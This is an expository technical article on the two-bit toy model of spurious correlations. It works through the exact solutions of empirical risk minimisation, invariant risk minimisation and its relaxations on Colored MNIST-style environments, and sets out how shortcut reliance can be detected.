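# Two-bit toy environments for studying spurious correlations, and what they can show about real distribution shifts

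## Shortcuts, environments and the two-bit model

A classifier learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. A spurious correlation, or shortcut, is a pattern that helps it predict the label in the training examples but stops helping, or misleads it, in data from elsewhere. The two-bit model is about the smallest problem in which this can happen. It has one label and two inputs, all of which take only two values. One input agrees with the label equally often in every data source, while the other agrees with it often in some sources and rarely in others.

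Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) introduced the model in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* to examine a family of training methods designed to ignore shortcuts. They could solve it exactly, which nobody can do for a neural network trained on photographs. But most people care more about photographs than about the model itself, so its usefulness depends on how far its results hold for real data.

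### Cows, camels and the word "spurious"

Suppose someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network can get nearly all of these right by labeling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". If it does, it will mislabel a photograph of a cow on a sandy beach.

The cow and camel story in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) is a thought experiment, not a measurement. It adapts a real example about cows and adds the camels. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) printed three photographs of cows beside the labels that a commercial image-recognition service gave them. The service recognised the cow on an alpine pasture, but it missed one of the two cows by the sea and labelled the other only as a mammal.

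In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tidal range and the brightness of the night. These are correlated because both follow the phase of the moon, but changing the tide would not change the light. Although the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, it is reliable, and a program that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well.

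Bell and Wang coded 65 machine-learning papers in the first round of their survey and found that very few defined spurious correlations causally. The others used practical criteria: whether the correlation is relevant to the task, whether it generalises to unseen data, whether a human would use it, or whether it causes harm. Work on the two-bit model uses the generalisation criterion. For Arjovsky and colleagues, a correlation is spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, similarly distinguish stable features, which stay predictive across environments, from shortcuts, which predict only under particular training conditions.

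On this reading, the moonlight is a stable feature. Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on where the classifier will be used. If all the photographs it classifies come from the same pastures and deserts, a green background is a good cue for a cow.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a shortcut can arise. The label may cause the misleading feature, a hidden factor may cause both the label and the feature (confounding), or the process that selects examples for the dataset may favour certain combinations of the two (selection bias). The cows and camels are a case of selection bias, since a cow doesn't cause the ground to be green.

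### Environments and worst-case loss

Because a shortcut is a relation that changes, detecting it requires data from more than one setting. An environment is such a setting (a place, a period, a data source) with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. In the example, one environment might be a country where 80% of the cow photographs show green pasture, and another a country where 90% do. The link between cow and green is strong in both countries but not equally strong, and a training method could use this difference to detect the shortcut.

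Researchers commonly discard this evidence by shuffling their data. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The digits came from different writers under different conditions, and MNIST's makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. After the shuffle, researchers can no longer see what varies from writer to writer.

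Training environments are the ones from which the learner has labelled data. Test environments are the ones on which somebody later judges the predictor, and they may include settings that nobody has sampled. Write E for the whole set of environments that matter, training and test alike, and L(f, e) for the average loss of a predictor f in environment e. A loss is a score for how bad a prediction is. Kamath and colleagues let the predictor output any real number, whose sign gives the predicted class, and mostly use the square loss, half the squared difference between output and label. The aim is then a predictor with a small worst-case loss:

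worst-case loss of f = the largest value of L(f, e) over all e in E

The worst-case loss is strictly a supremum, since with infinitely many environments the loss may approach a ceiling without reaching it. Minimising it is demanding because a new environment may differ greatly from the training ones, and the learner gets no data from it in advance. Methods for adapting to a new setting usually need some such data, and much of the work on robustness covers only distributions close to the training one. The learner also cannot compute the worst case, because E contains environments it has never seen, so every method discussed below minimises a substitute that uses the training environments alone.

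### The model

The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input, X1, equals Y except with probability α, when it takes the opposite value. The second input, X2, equals Y except with probability β. The two errors are independent of each other once Y is known. A pair (α, β) therefore describes an environment completely, and the probability of any combination of values is a product of three numbers:

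P(X1, X2, Y) = ½ × (1 − α if X1 = Y, otherwise α) × (1 − β if X2 = Y, otherwise β)

In the environment (0.25, 0.1), X1 is right 75% of the time and X2 is right 90% of the time. The eight combinations have these probabilities:

| X1 | X2 | Y = +1 | Y = −1 | Either label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.3375 | 0.0125 | 0.35 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.0375 | 0.1125 | 0.15 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.1125 | 0.0375 | 0.15 |
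| −1 | −1 | 0.0125 | 0.3375 | 0.35 |

The top left entry, for instance, is ½ × 0.75 × 0.9. The four cells in which X1 equals Y sum to 0.75, and the four in which X2 equals Y sum to 0.9.

In the basic version of the problem, α stays the same in every environment and β can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so X1 is the stable feature and X2 the spurious one. If (α, β) changes from (0.25, 0.1) to (0.25, 0.9), a rule that copies X1 still errs 25% of the time, while the error rate of a rule that copies X2 rises from 10% to 90%. Over all possible values of β, the worst-case error rate of the rule that copies X2 approaches 100%.

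In this model, X2 is "spurious" only in the sense that β changes between environments and α does not. The recipe generates both inputs from the label in the same way, so a reader who saw only the table could not tell which was the shortcut. Knowing the table's causal origin would not be possible either, because different causal processes can produce the same table. One could draw X1 first and occasionally flip it to get Y. One could also start with an X2 unrelated to the label and discard examples until the two agreed 90% of the time, which would be selection bias.

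The model also covers only one kind of change, correlation shift. As long as α and β are strictly between 0 and 1, all four combinations of inputs occur in every environment, and only their frequencies and their relation to the label differ. The cow on the beach is a slightly different case, because a beach is neither pasture nor desert. The two-bit equivalent would be a cow in the desert. Some later papers extend the model. *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (2024), for example, keeps the two bits and adds a third parameter for noise that differs between environments.

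### From Colored MNIST to two bits

Kamath and colleagues based the two-bit model on Colored MNIST, the dataset of red and green handwritten digits on which Arjovsky and colleagues had demonstrated their method. In that dataset, a digit's colour predicts its label in training but is misleading at test time. The two-bit model replaces each image with two bits: X1 for the digit's class (0 to 4 or 5 to 9) and X2 for its colour. The environment (0.25, 0.1) in the table above corresponds to one of the two original training environments, and the other is (0.25, 0.2).

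A network's behaviour on Colored MNIST would match the two-bit solution exactly if the network could recognise digits perfectly and training found the best possible solution on unlimited data. In practice, the losses are estimated from finite data, the network may misread digits, and the optimiser may not find the best solution. Any of these could explain why a trained network does badly in a new environment, and so could the training objective itself.

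Two-bit environments eliminate these other possible causes of failure. There are only four possible inputs, so a predictor is four numbers, and one can calculate the loss from the table of probabilities without drawing a sample. Any remaining failure is due to the objective. This was useful in 2021 because basic questions about the new method were open: whether the practical algorithm came close to the principle behind it, whether invariant predictors always do well in unseen environments, and how many training environments one needs.

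Wang and colleagues give a similar reason for using their own small models, which separate the effect of the objective from feature discovery, optimisation and model selection. This is a good reason, but it also means that small models leave out all three. For example, a two-bit model supplies the stable feature directly, whereas a network trained on photographs has to find it.

### Four training objectives

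Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data. If each training environment contributes equally, this amounts to:

ERM: minimise Σ L(f, e)

where the sum Σ, here and below, runs over the training environments. In practice the losses are averages over a finite sample. In the exact analysis they are expectations under the true distribution. Either way, a shortcut that lowers the total is welcome, and the objective contains no term for how the shortcut varies.

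The alternative that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed begins with the idea of an invariant predictor. Split the predictor into a representation φ, which extracts something from the input, and a classifier w, which turns what φ extracts into a prediction. The predictor is invariant if one and the same w is the best possible choice in every environment:

f = w∘φ is invariant if, for every e, no other classifier v gives L(v∘φ, e) < L(w∘φ, e)

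For the square and logistic losses, this is possible exactly when the average label, given what φ extracts, is the same in all environments. In the two-bit model with α = 0.25, if φ keeps only X1, the average of Y when X1 is +1 is 1 − 2α, or 0.5, whatever the value of β. If φ keeps only X2, the average of Y when X2 is +1 is 1 − 2β, which is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.6 in the other, so no single classifier is optimal in both. A representation that discards all the input also meets the condition, since the average label is 0 in every environment, but it is useless for prediction.

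Invariance alone is therefore not enough to pick a predictor. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) adds the requirement of low training loss:

IRM: minimise Σ L(f, e), allowing only predictors f that are invariant across the training environments

This is hard to compute for anything larger than a toy, because checking a single candidate φ means solving a separate optimisation problem in each environment. Scalar IRM makes the check easier by restricting the classifier to multiplying its input by a number. Once that number is absorbed into the predictor f, we only need to check whether rescaling the output could lower the loss. Let G(f, e) be the derivative of L(w·f, e) with respect to w at w = 1. For the losses used here, if this derivative is zero, no other multiplier gives a lower loss.

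Scalar IRM: minimise Σ L(f, e), subject to G(f, e) = 0 for every training environment e

With the square loss, G(f, e) is the average of (f − Y)·f in environment e. In the same two training environments, a predictor that outputs X1 at full strength, +1 or −1, fails the check because halving its output lowers the loss. The predictor 0.5·X1 passes in both. The predictor 0.8·X2 passes where β is 0.1 but fails where β is 0.2, because the best multiple of X2 in that environment is 0.6. The check therefore catches some shortcuts. Every invariant predictor passes it, but some predictors that pass are not invariant, and Kamath and colleagues' main counterexample relies on this.

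IRMv1 is the version that people actually run. It turns the strict condition into a penalty:

IRMv1: minimise Σ ( L(f, e) + λ·G(f, e)² )

The weight λ sets how strongly the method penalizes violations of the condition. At λ = 0 the method is ordinary training, and as λ grows without limit it approaches scalar IRM. Only f has trainable parameters; the multiplier stays at 1 and is used to measure the slope. Grunenwald and colleagues still use this formula for text classifiers in 2026. Many papers use "IRM" for all three versions, which makes it easy to assume wrongly that the practical algorithm has the properties of the ideal one.

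### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these methods comes from four kinds of work. Exact theory can prove which predictor an objective favors in the two-bit model or a close variant, but it can't prove that data from a hospital or photo archive resemble the model. Experiments on synthetic data, such as Colored MNIST, use real networks and finite samples, but the researcher still sets the strength of the shortcut. Comparisons across benchmarks test whether methods that do well on these synthetic datasets also do well on others. Studies of real shifts use data in which nobody planted the shortcut. They come closest to the cases people worry about, but α and β aren't known in advance because nobody set them, and it may be unclear whether any feature is stable.

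## Theory: how ordinary training comes to rely on the shortcut

If we assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, we can work out by hand how much ordinary training (ERM) comes to rely on the shortcut in the two-bit model.

### From two environments to four predictions

The Colored MNIST training environments are (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2). Each loss is an average over the same eight combinations of X1, X2 and Y, so adding the two losses amounts to mixing the two tables of probabilities. In an equal mixture, X1 is still wrong 25% of the time, and X2 is wrong 15% of the time, halfway between 10% and 20%. Running ERM on both environments is therefore equivalent to running it on a single environment, (0.25, 0.15).

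Under the square loss, the best output for any input is the average label of the examples with that input. When X1 and X2 are both +1, either both are right, with probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375, or both are wrong, with probability 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. When X1 is +1 and X2 is −1, the label is +1 if only X1 is right (0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125) and −1 if only X2 is right (0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125). Each probability also carries a factor of ½ for the label, which cancels:

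E[Y | X1 = +1, X2 = +1] = (0.6375 − 0.0375) / (0.6375 + 0.0375) = 0.8889

E[Y | X1 = +1, X2 = −1] = (0.1125 − 0.2125) / (0.1125 + 0.2125) = −0.3077

The other two predictions are the same numbers with the signs reversed, which gives the ERM predictor that Kamath and colleagues report:

| | X2 = +1 | X2 = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 = +1 | 0.8889 | −0.3077 |
| X1 = −1 | 0.3077 | −0.8889 |

The sign in every cell matches X2, so X1 affects how confident the prediction is but never which class it favours. Following X2 is right on the training mixture because the two inputs disagree in 32.5% of the examples, and X2 is correct in about 65% of those. Copying X2 gives an error rate of 15%, compared with 25% for copying X1.

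At (0.25, 0.9) the ERM predictor therefore errs 90% of the time, like any rule that copies X2, and its square loss is 0.985. Most of this loss (0.577) comes from examples where X1 is right and X2 is wrong, and another 0.401 comes from examples where both are wrong and the predictor is confidently mistaken. The stable predictor 0.5·X1 has a loss of 0.375 here, as it does in every other environment. The ERM predictor does worse even than a predictor that always outputs 0, which favors neither class and has a loss of 0.5.

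### When the decision follows X2

The same calculation with letters in place of numbers gives the prediction for conflicting inputs:

E[Y | X1 = +1, X2 = −1] = (β − α) / (α + β − 2αβ)

where β is now the pooled error rate of X2. The denominator is positive, so the sign depends only on β − α. If β is below α, and both are below one half, the prediction is negative and the decision follows X2. If β is above α, it follows X1. When the inputs agree, the decision follows both. So ERM treats the inputs like two witnesses of known reliability, and believes the more reliable one when they contradict each other.

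The logistic loss leads to the same rule. Its best output is the logarithm of the odds that the label is +1, and because the errors of X1 and X2 are independent given the label, their contributions add up:

log-odds = X1 · ln((1 − α)/α) + X2 · ln((1 − β)/β)

With α = 0.25 and β = 0.15, the weights on X1 and X2 are 1.10 and 1.73, so the prediction follows X2 whenever the two features disagree. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) discusses this kind of sum as a way to combine predictions from stable and spurious features.

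The rule depends only on the pooled β, so ERM would learn the same predictor from environments with β values of 0.05 and 0.25 as from two environments at 0.15. Changing the amount of data from each environment can change the predictor even if the environments stay the same. With equal shares from β = 0.1 and β = 0.45, the pooled value is 0.275 and the decision follows X1. If the first environment supplies nine times as much data as the second, the pooled value falls to 0.135 and the decision follows X2.

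Results in richer settings are similar. *Freeze then Train* (2022) analyses a two-layer linear network whose last layer is retrained on the test environment. Roughly, ERM's features are guaranteed to be good enough for this retraining only if the stable feature is less noisy than the spurious one. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports an experiment on clinical data with planted correlations. Methods designed for new environments improved significantly on ERM only when the planted correlation was extreme. ERM then relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it was flipped. A possible explanation, suggested by the two-bit rule, is that a moderately reliable shortcut doesn't outweigh the rest of a patient's record.

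### When the stable feature has no noise

Suppose α is 0, so that X1 is always right. The formula for conflicting inputs becomes β/β, which is 1, and the prediction when both inputs are +1 is also 1. The best predictor is simply X1. X2 may be right 85% or 99% of the time in training, but it has nothing to add. (If X2 is never wrong in training, conflicting inputs never occur there, and the training loss places no constraint on what the predictor does with them.)

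A little noise makes the prediction depend on X2 again. With α = 0.01 and a pooled β of 0.15, the prediction for X1 = +1 is 0.996 when X2 agrees with X1 and 0.892 when it does not. The decision follows X1 in both cases.

This explanation of shortcuts therefore needs a noisy stable feature, and Colored MNIST has one by design. The shape of a digit nearly always reveals its class, and the noise comes from flipping a quarter of the labels at random. In many other tasks, the stable feature determines the label. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting hair colour from photographs of celebrities, where the hair is visible in the picture. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) made the same objection to earlier theory,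 arguing that explanations in which the shortcut supplies missing information don't apply when the stable feature already determines the label.

Both groups found that trained classifiers still use shortcuts in such tasks, so there must be at least one other cause. The two-bit calculation can't reveal it, because it leaves out finite data and imperfect optimisation.

### The verdict depends on the test

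The 90% error rate comes from testing where the correlation has reversed. For other values of β, the square loss of the ERM predictor from the first example follows a straight line:

loss at (0.25, β) = 0.0645 + 1.0227β

| Test β | ERM errors | ERM square loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.167 |
| 0.20 | 20% | 0.269 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.320 |
| 0.30 | 30% | 0.371 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.576 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.985 |

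The stable predictor has a 25% error rate and a square loss of 0.375 in every row. ERM has higher accuracy until β reaches 0.25, and lower loss until β reaches about 0.304. Between these two values, ERM makes more mistakes but still has a lower loss, because it can make stronger predictions when X1 and X2 agree, whereas the stable predictor's output always has magnitude 0.5. Once β exceeds about 0.426, ERM has a higher loss than a predictor that always outputs 0.

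ERM is the better choice for someone who expects β to change only slightly, say from its training average of 0.15 to 0.22. The argument for the stable predictor is that it minimizes the worst-case loss. At β = 0.5, X2 carries no information about the label, and no predictor can get its loss below 0.375 using X1 alone. Every predictor's worst-case loss is therefore at least 0.375. The stable predictor attains this bound because its loss is 0.375 at every β.

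But the stable predictor isn't the best choice for every environment. At (0.25, 0.9), a rule that outputs the opposite of X2 would err only 10% of the time. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* aims to recover this kind of gain without labels from the new environment. It treats the stable predictor's outputs as provisional labels and corrects for their known errors. This is possible in the two-bit model because the rate at which X1 and X2 agree reveals β once we know α. At (0.25, 0.9) they agree 30% of the time, and if α is 0.25, only a β of 0.9 is consistent with that rate. The method requires unlabelled examples from the new environment, which the worst-case problem does not provide.

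The choice of environments affects benchmark results too. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) examined this on Colored MNIST, whose usual three environments have colour–label correlations of +90%, +80% and −90% (β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9). The baseline methods did well on the first two and badly on the third. The gap between worst and median accuracy remained large after adding a +70% environment, but was much smaller when the set included a −80% environment.

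The pooling rule predicts this pattern, assuming training uses every environment except the −90% one. With +70% added, the training values of β are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.2. This is below the 25% label noise, so ERM relies on colour. With −80% added instead, the values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, which average 0.37. This is above the noise, so ERM relies on the digit. Including a second reversed environment in an evaluation may therefore make ERM look robust only because the training data then contain the reversal.

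### A constant error rate can hide reliance

In Kamath and colleagues' other main example, the training environments are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25). The pooled β is 0.225, so X1 is now the more reliable input. The ERM predictions are 0.9375 when both inputs are +1 and 0.4464 when X1 is +1 and X2 is −1. Both are positive, so the decision follows X1, and the predictor errs 10% of the time whatever the value of β. Its accuracy therefore equals that of the stable predictor 0.8·X1.

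Its loss does change with the environment:

loss at (0.1, β) = 0.1064 + 0.2192β

The ERM loss is 0.150 and 0.161 in the two training environments and 0.304 at (0.1, 0.9), while the stable predictor's loss is 0.18 in all three. ERM has the lower loss when β is below about 0.336. Kamath and colleagues report an ERM loss of 0.28 at (0.1, 0.9), but the loss calculated from their own predictions is 0.304. *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* gives 0.30 for the same case.

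This makes no difference to users who need only the predicted class, but it matters to those who rely on the probabilities. An output f corresponds to a probability of (1 + f)/2 that the label is +1, so the predictor assigns its predicted label a probability of about 97% when the inputs agree and 72% when they conflict. A user who acts only on predictions with a probability of at least 90% will therefore act only when X2 agrees with X1. In the environment (0.1, 0.9), the two inputs agree in 18% of cases, and the prediction is right in exactly half of those. The predictions the user ignores are right almost 99% of the time.

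Worst-group accuracy, the usual robustness metric, would not show any of this. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports this metric, which is the lowest accuracy over groups of examples, including small groups in which the spurious attribute conflicts with the label. In the first example, the ERM predictor scores 0% because it misclassifies every example in which X2 conflicts with the label. In the second, it scores 90% because its error rate is 10% in every group.

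### Detecting reliance

There are several ways to find out whether a predictor uses X2. One can reverse its correlation with the label, or remove the correlation by making X2 a coin flip (β = 0.5). One can also blank out the input, or look directly at the weight it receives. Both ERM predictors have the form w1·X1 + w2·X2, so all of these checks are easy to compute. The stable predictor's value is in brackets where it helps:

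| Check | Trained at α = 0.25 | Trained at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, correlation reversed (β = 0.9) | 90% (25%) | 10% (10%) |
| Loss, correlation reversed | 0.985 (0.375) | 0.304 (0.18) |
| Errors, correlation removed (β = 0.5) | 50% (25%) | 10% (10%) |
| Loss, correlation removed | 0.576 (0.375) | 0.216 (0.18) |
| Errors, X2 set to 0 | 25% (25%) | 10% (10%) |
| Loss, X2 set to 0 | 0.397 (0.375) | 0.186 (0.18) |
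| Weight w1 on X1 | 0.291 (0.5) | 0.692 (0.8) |
| Weight w2 on X2 | 0.598 (0) | 0.246 (0) |

Reversal gives the clearest signal, but only if one looks at the loss, because checks that count only predicted classes miss the second predictor. For example, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines shortcuts by a model's performance on samples whose features conflict, and on such samples the second predictor always predicts the class that X1 indicates.

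*UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, searches the training data for natural reversals, which are examples that contain a cue but have a label that contradicts it. A cue passes the screen if the classifier predicts the cue's associated label significantly more often on these examples than on examples without the cue. Only cues that pass are then tested with counterfactual texts. X2 would pass the screen for the first predictor, which gives the cue's label to all the contradicting examples. For the second predictor, X2 would never reach the counterfactual test, because that predictor gives the cue's label to 10% of the contradicting examples, no more often than when the cue is absent.

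Blanking out X2 can also mislead in another way. The first predictor becomes 0.291·X1, which has the same error rate as the stable predictor. The check shows that the predictor has learned something from X1, but not that X2 outweighs X1 whenever both are present. It also gives the predictor an input of 0, which never occurs in the data. *FiLoRA* (2026) uses a fuller version of removal and compares a model's internal representations under three conditions: all features, core features only and spurious features only. Labels were almost as easy to separate with only the spurious features as with only the core ones. This shows that the spurious features carry usable information about the label, but not how the model makes predictions when the core and spurious features conflict.

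In both examples, the weights show how much the model relies on the shortcut, without a test in a new environment. But a neural network has no single weight for "colour" or "background", so researchers often use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a concept from the network's internal activations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that such probes often reach high accuracy while themselves relying heavily on features that merely correlate with the concept.

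Whether a model relies too much on a shortcut also depends on the baseline. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) measures reliance by feeding a model inputs that cover all combinations of two features evenly and recording how closely its decisions track each one. It then subtracts the score of the best possible classifier for the training distribution, because some use of a correlated feature can be optimal. By this measure, both ERM predictors have a shortcut bias of exactly zero, including the one that errs 90% of the time at (0.25, 0.9), because each is the best classifier for its own training data. The measure detects faults in learning, such as a network's preference for features that are easy to extract, and the two-bit model has no such faults.

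## Theory: when training for invariance works and when it backfires

Ordinary training (ERM) relies on X2 even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so any fix must change the objective. We can also solve invariant risk minimisation (IRM) exactly in the two-bit model. Full IRM always finds the stable predictor. Scalar IRM, the relaxed version on which the practical algorithm is based, finds it when X1 is as noisy as in Colored MNIST. But when X1 is more reliable, scalar IRM can select a predictor that relies on X2 more than ERM's does.

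### Full IRM

With only four possible inputs, all a representation can do is put some of them in the same group. IRM requires the average label within each group to be the same in every training environment. Kamath and colleagues worked through all 15 possible groups. These are the ones that matter:

| Group of inputs | Average label | Changes with β? |
|---|---|---|
| X1 = +1 | 1 − 2α | No |
| X1 = −1 | 2α − 1 | No |
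| X1 and X2 agree | 0 | No |
| X1 and X2 disagree | 0 | No |
| All four inputs | 0 | No |
| X2 = +1 | 1 − 2β | Yes |

The average of Y also changes with β for single inputs and groups of three. An invariant representation must therefore keep all four inputs together, sort them by X1, or sort them by whether X1 and X2 agree. Only sorting by X1 gives a predictor other than zero. In the training environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), that predictor is 0.5·X1, and IRM selects it because it has lower loss than the zero predictor. The same argument works for other values of α.

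### The four solutions of scalar IRM

Scalar IRM checks only whether multiplying the whole output by some number would lower the loss. Kamath and colleagues first used numerical methods to find the predictors that pass this check. Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, then sent them a short derivation for odd predictors, whose output changes sign when both inputs do. In the two-bit model, these are exactly the predictors of the form f = w1·X1 + w2·X2.

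Write a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β. The average of X1·Y is then a, the average of X2·Y is b, and the average of X1·X2 is ab, because the two errors are independent. Under the square loss, a predictor passes the check in an environment if the average of f² equals the average of f·Y:

w1² + w2² + 2·w1·w2·a·b = w1·a + w2·b

This has to hold in both training environments, which share a but have different values b1 and b2. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

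2·w1·w2·a·(b1 − b2) = w2·(b1 − b2)

and, since b1 and b2 differ, 2·w1·w2·a = w2. There are two ways to satisfy this.

If w2 = 0, the original equation becomes w1² = w1·a, so w1 is either 0 (the zero predictor) or a (the stable predictor).

If w2 is not 0, we can divide by it to get w1 = 1/(2a). Putting this back into the original equation makes the terms containing b cancel, leaving w1² + w2² = ½, and so

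w2 = ±√(½ − 1/(4a²))

The expression under the root is positive only if a² is greater than ½, which means α is below 0.1464 or above 0.8536. At α = 0.25, a is 0.5 and the expression equals −½, so there are no extra solutions. Scalar IRM then has the same two candidates as full IRM and also selects 0.5·X1.

None of the solutions depends on b, so a predictor that passes in two environments passes in every environment with the same α. Collecting more environments therefore cannot eliminate the extra solutions.

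### The failure at α = 0.1

In the training environments (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), a is 0.8 and all four solutions exist. The table adds ERM for comparison:

| Predictor | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8·X1 (IRM) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.625·X1 + 0.331·X2 (scalar IRM) | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.382 |
| 0.625·X1 − 0.331·X2 | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.118 |
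| 0.692·X1 + 0.246·X2 (ERM) | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.304 |

Of the four predictors that pass the check, scalar IRM selects the one with the lowest training loss, which is the one that puts positive weight on X2. At (0.1, 0.9), this predictor's loss is more than twice the stable predictor's and also higher than ERM's.

The check misses this predictor because two errors cancel in the average it computes. When both inputs are +1, the predictor outputs 0.956, while the average label is 0.946 in one training environment and 0.929 in the other. When X1 is +1 and X2 is −1, it outputs 0.294, while the average label is 0.385 or 0.5, depending on the environment. The output is too strong when the inputs agree and too weak when they conflict, and these errors cancel exactly in each environment. Full IRM could correct each output separately, which a single multiplier cannot do, and would reveal that the two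 environments need different corrections.

Arjovsky and colleagues chose this simple check for practical reasons. The obvious alternative is to measure the distance between the current classifier and the best one in each environment. They showed that when a representation shrinks the spurious feature without removing it, the best classifier magnifies the feature to compensate. The distance therefore grows without bound as the feature's scale approaches zero, and drops to zero only once the feature is gone. The slope used in IRMv1 changes smoothly instead. They also argued that a single multiplier is as informative as any linear classifier. Kamath and colleagues agree, but correcting the four outputs above would take a nonlinear classifier.

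### When scalar IRM selects the wrong solution

A predictor that passes the check has loss ½·(1 − w1·a − w2·b). Comparing the two relevant candidates shows that the one using X2 has the lower training loss when

b > a·√(2a² − 1)

where b is now the average over the training environments. At α = 0.1 this means an average β below about 0.288; Kamath and colleagues give 0.28. If the average lies between 0.288 and 0.712, scalar IRM selects the stable predictor, and above that it selects the solution with negative weight on X2. Adding environments helps only if it moves the average into the middle range. The cleaner the stable feature, the stronger the shortcut has to be: at α = 0.05 the average β must be below about 0.146, and at α = 0 the failure disappears.

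The failure is also milder than "worse than ERM" suggests, because only the strength of the predictions suffers. In both extra solutions, the weight on X1 is larger in absolute value than the weight on X2 when 0 < α < 0.1464. The predicted class therefore always follows X1, and the error rate stays at α in every environment.

When the shortcut is very strong, this makes scalar IRM much better than ERM. With α at 0.1 and training values of 0.03 and 0.07 for β, ERM's decisions follow X2. If β is 0.9 at test time, ERM errs 90% of the time and has a loss of 0.926. Scalar IRM still selects 0.625·X1 + 0.331·X2, which errs 10% of the time in the same test environment and has a loss of 0.382.

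In another respect the problem is wider than the derivation suggests, because the threshold of 0.1464 applies only to odd predictors. Kamath and colleagues concentrated on these because the problem is symmetric and the ERM and IRM solutions are odd. Without the restriction, scalar IRM can also fail at higher noise. Take α = 0.2 and training β of 0.1 and 0.2, and consider this lopsided predictor:

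| | X2 = +1 | X2 = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 = +1 | 0.765 | 0.55 |
| X1 = −1 | −0.55 | −0.439 |

This predictor passes the check at every β, up to rounding. Its average training loss is 0.3182, slightly below the stable predictor's 0.32, so scalar IRM will not select the stable predictor. The damage is small, since the loss at (0.2, 0.9) is only 0.338. When the average training β is 0.15, predictors of this kind have lower training loss than the stable one for every α from 0.1464 to about 0.223. At α = 0.25 they don't for any training values of β, so scalar IRM's success in the original example does not depend on the restriction.

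### Raising λ makes it worse

In the α = 0.1 example, Kamath and colleagues found that the IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from ERM's predictor to scalar IRM's as the penalty weight λ grows. The weight on X1 falls from 0.692 to 0.625 and the weight on X2 rises from 0.246 to 0.331. Raising λ to stop a model from using the shortcut would therefore make the model rely on it more here.

The algebra shows why. To pass the check in both environments, the derivative G must not change with β, and its rate of change is proportional to

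w2·(2a·w1 − 1)

The penalty is zero if we either remove X2 or set w1 to 1/(2a), which is 0.625 here and close to ERM's value of 0.692. The second solution raises the average training loss from 0.156 to only 0.159, whereas removing X2 raises it to 0.18, so the objective favours the second solution.

These are exact minima. The IRMv1 objective can have several local minima even under the square loss, so Kamath and colleagues listed all its odd stationary points instead of running an optimiser. A trained network may reach a different solution. The paper's experiments with networks on Colored MNIST showed a related but weaker failure.

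A large λ causes a different problem when the data are finite. Kamath and colleagues took three environments with α = 0.25 and β of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, where scalar IRM works, and shifted the parameters slightly to imitate sampling error, so that α became 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251. No multiple of X1 is exactly right in all three of the shifted environments, so scalar IRM returns the zero predictor. IRMv1 gave nearly the same results as before for small λ, but its predictor dropped abruptly to zero as λ increased. λ should therefore grow with the amount of data, but they knew of no principled way to choose it.

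### The same failure under the logistic loss

Kamath and colleagues found the same failure when they repeated the analysis with the logistic loss instead of the square loss, for α = 0.05 and training β of 0.1 and 0.2. There are again four odd solutions. The stable predictor is 2.944·X1, but scalar IRM selects 2.944·X1 + 2.040·X2. ERM gives X1 the same weight but X2 a smaller one, 1.735.

At (0.05, 0.9), the logistic losses are 0.199 for the stable predictor, 0.442 for ERM and 0.522 for scalar IRM. The solution that uses X2 has a lower loss than the stable predictor for β below about 0.25. Similar failures occur for any α below about 0.077, a lower threshold than under the square loss.

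### Requiring equal losses

A possible remedy is to penalize differences in loss between training environments. In the table for α = 0.1, the stable predictor has the same loss in every environment, while the one that scalar IRM selects has training losses of 0.151 and 0.167, so the penalty would apply only to the second.

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed such a penalty before Kamath and colleagues published their counterexample. Their method, V-REx, adds the variance of the training losses to the objective:

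V-REx: minimise Σ L(f, e) + weight × variance of the losses L(f, e)

The reasoning is that future shifts may resemble the differences between training environments but be larger. If a predictor's loss rises a little from one environment to the next, it may rise much more under a larger shift in the same direction. Equalizing the losses can mean doing worse in the easiest environment, which Krueger and colleagues acknowledge is counter-intuitive.

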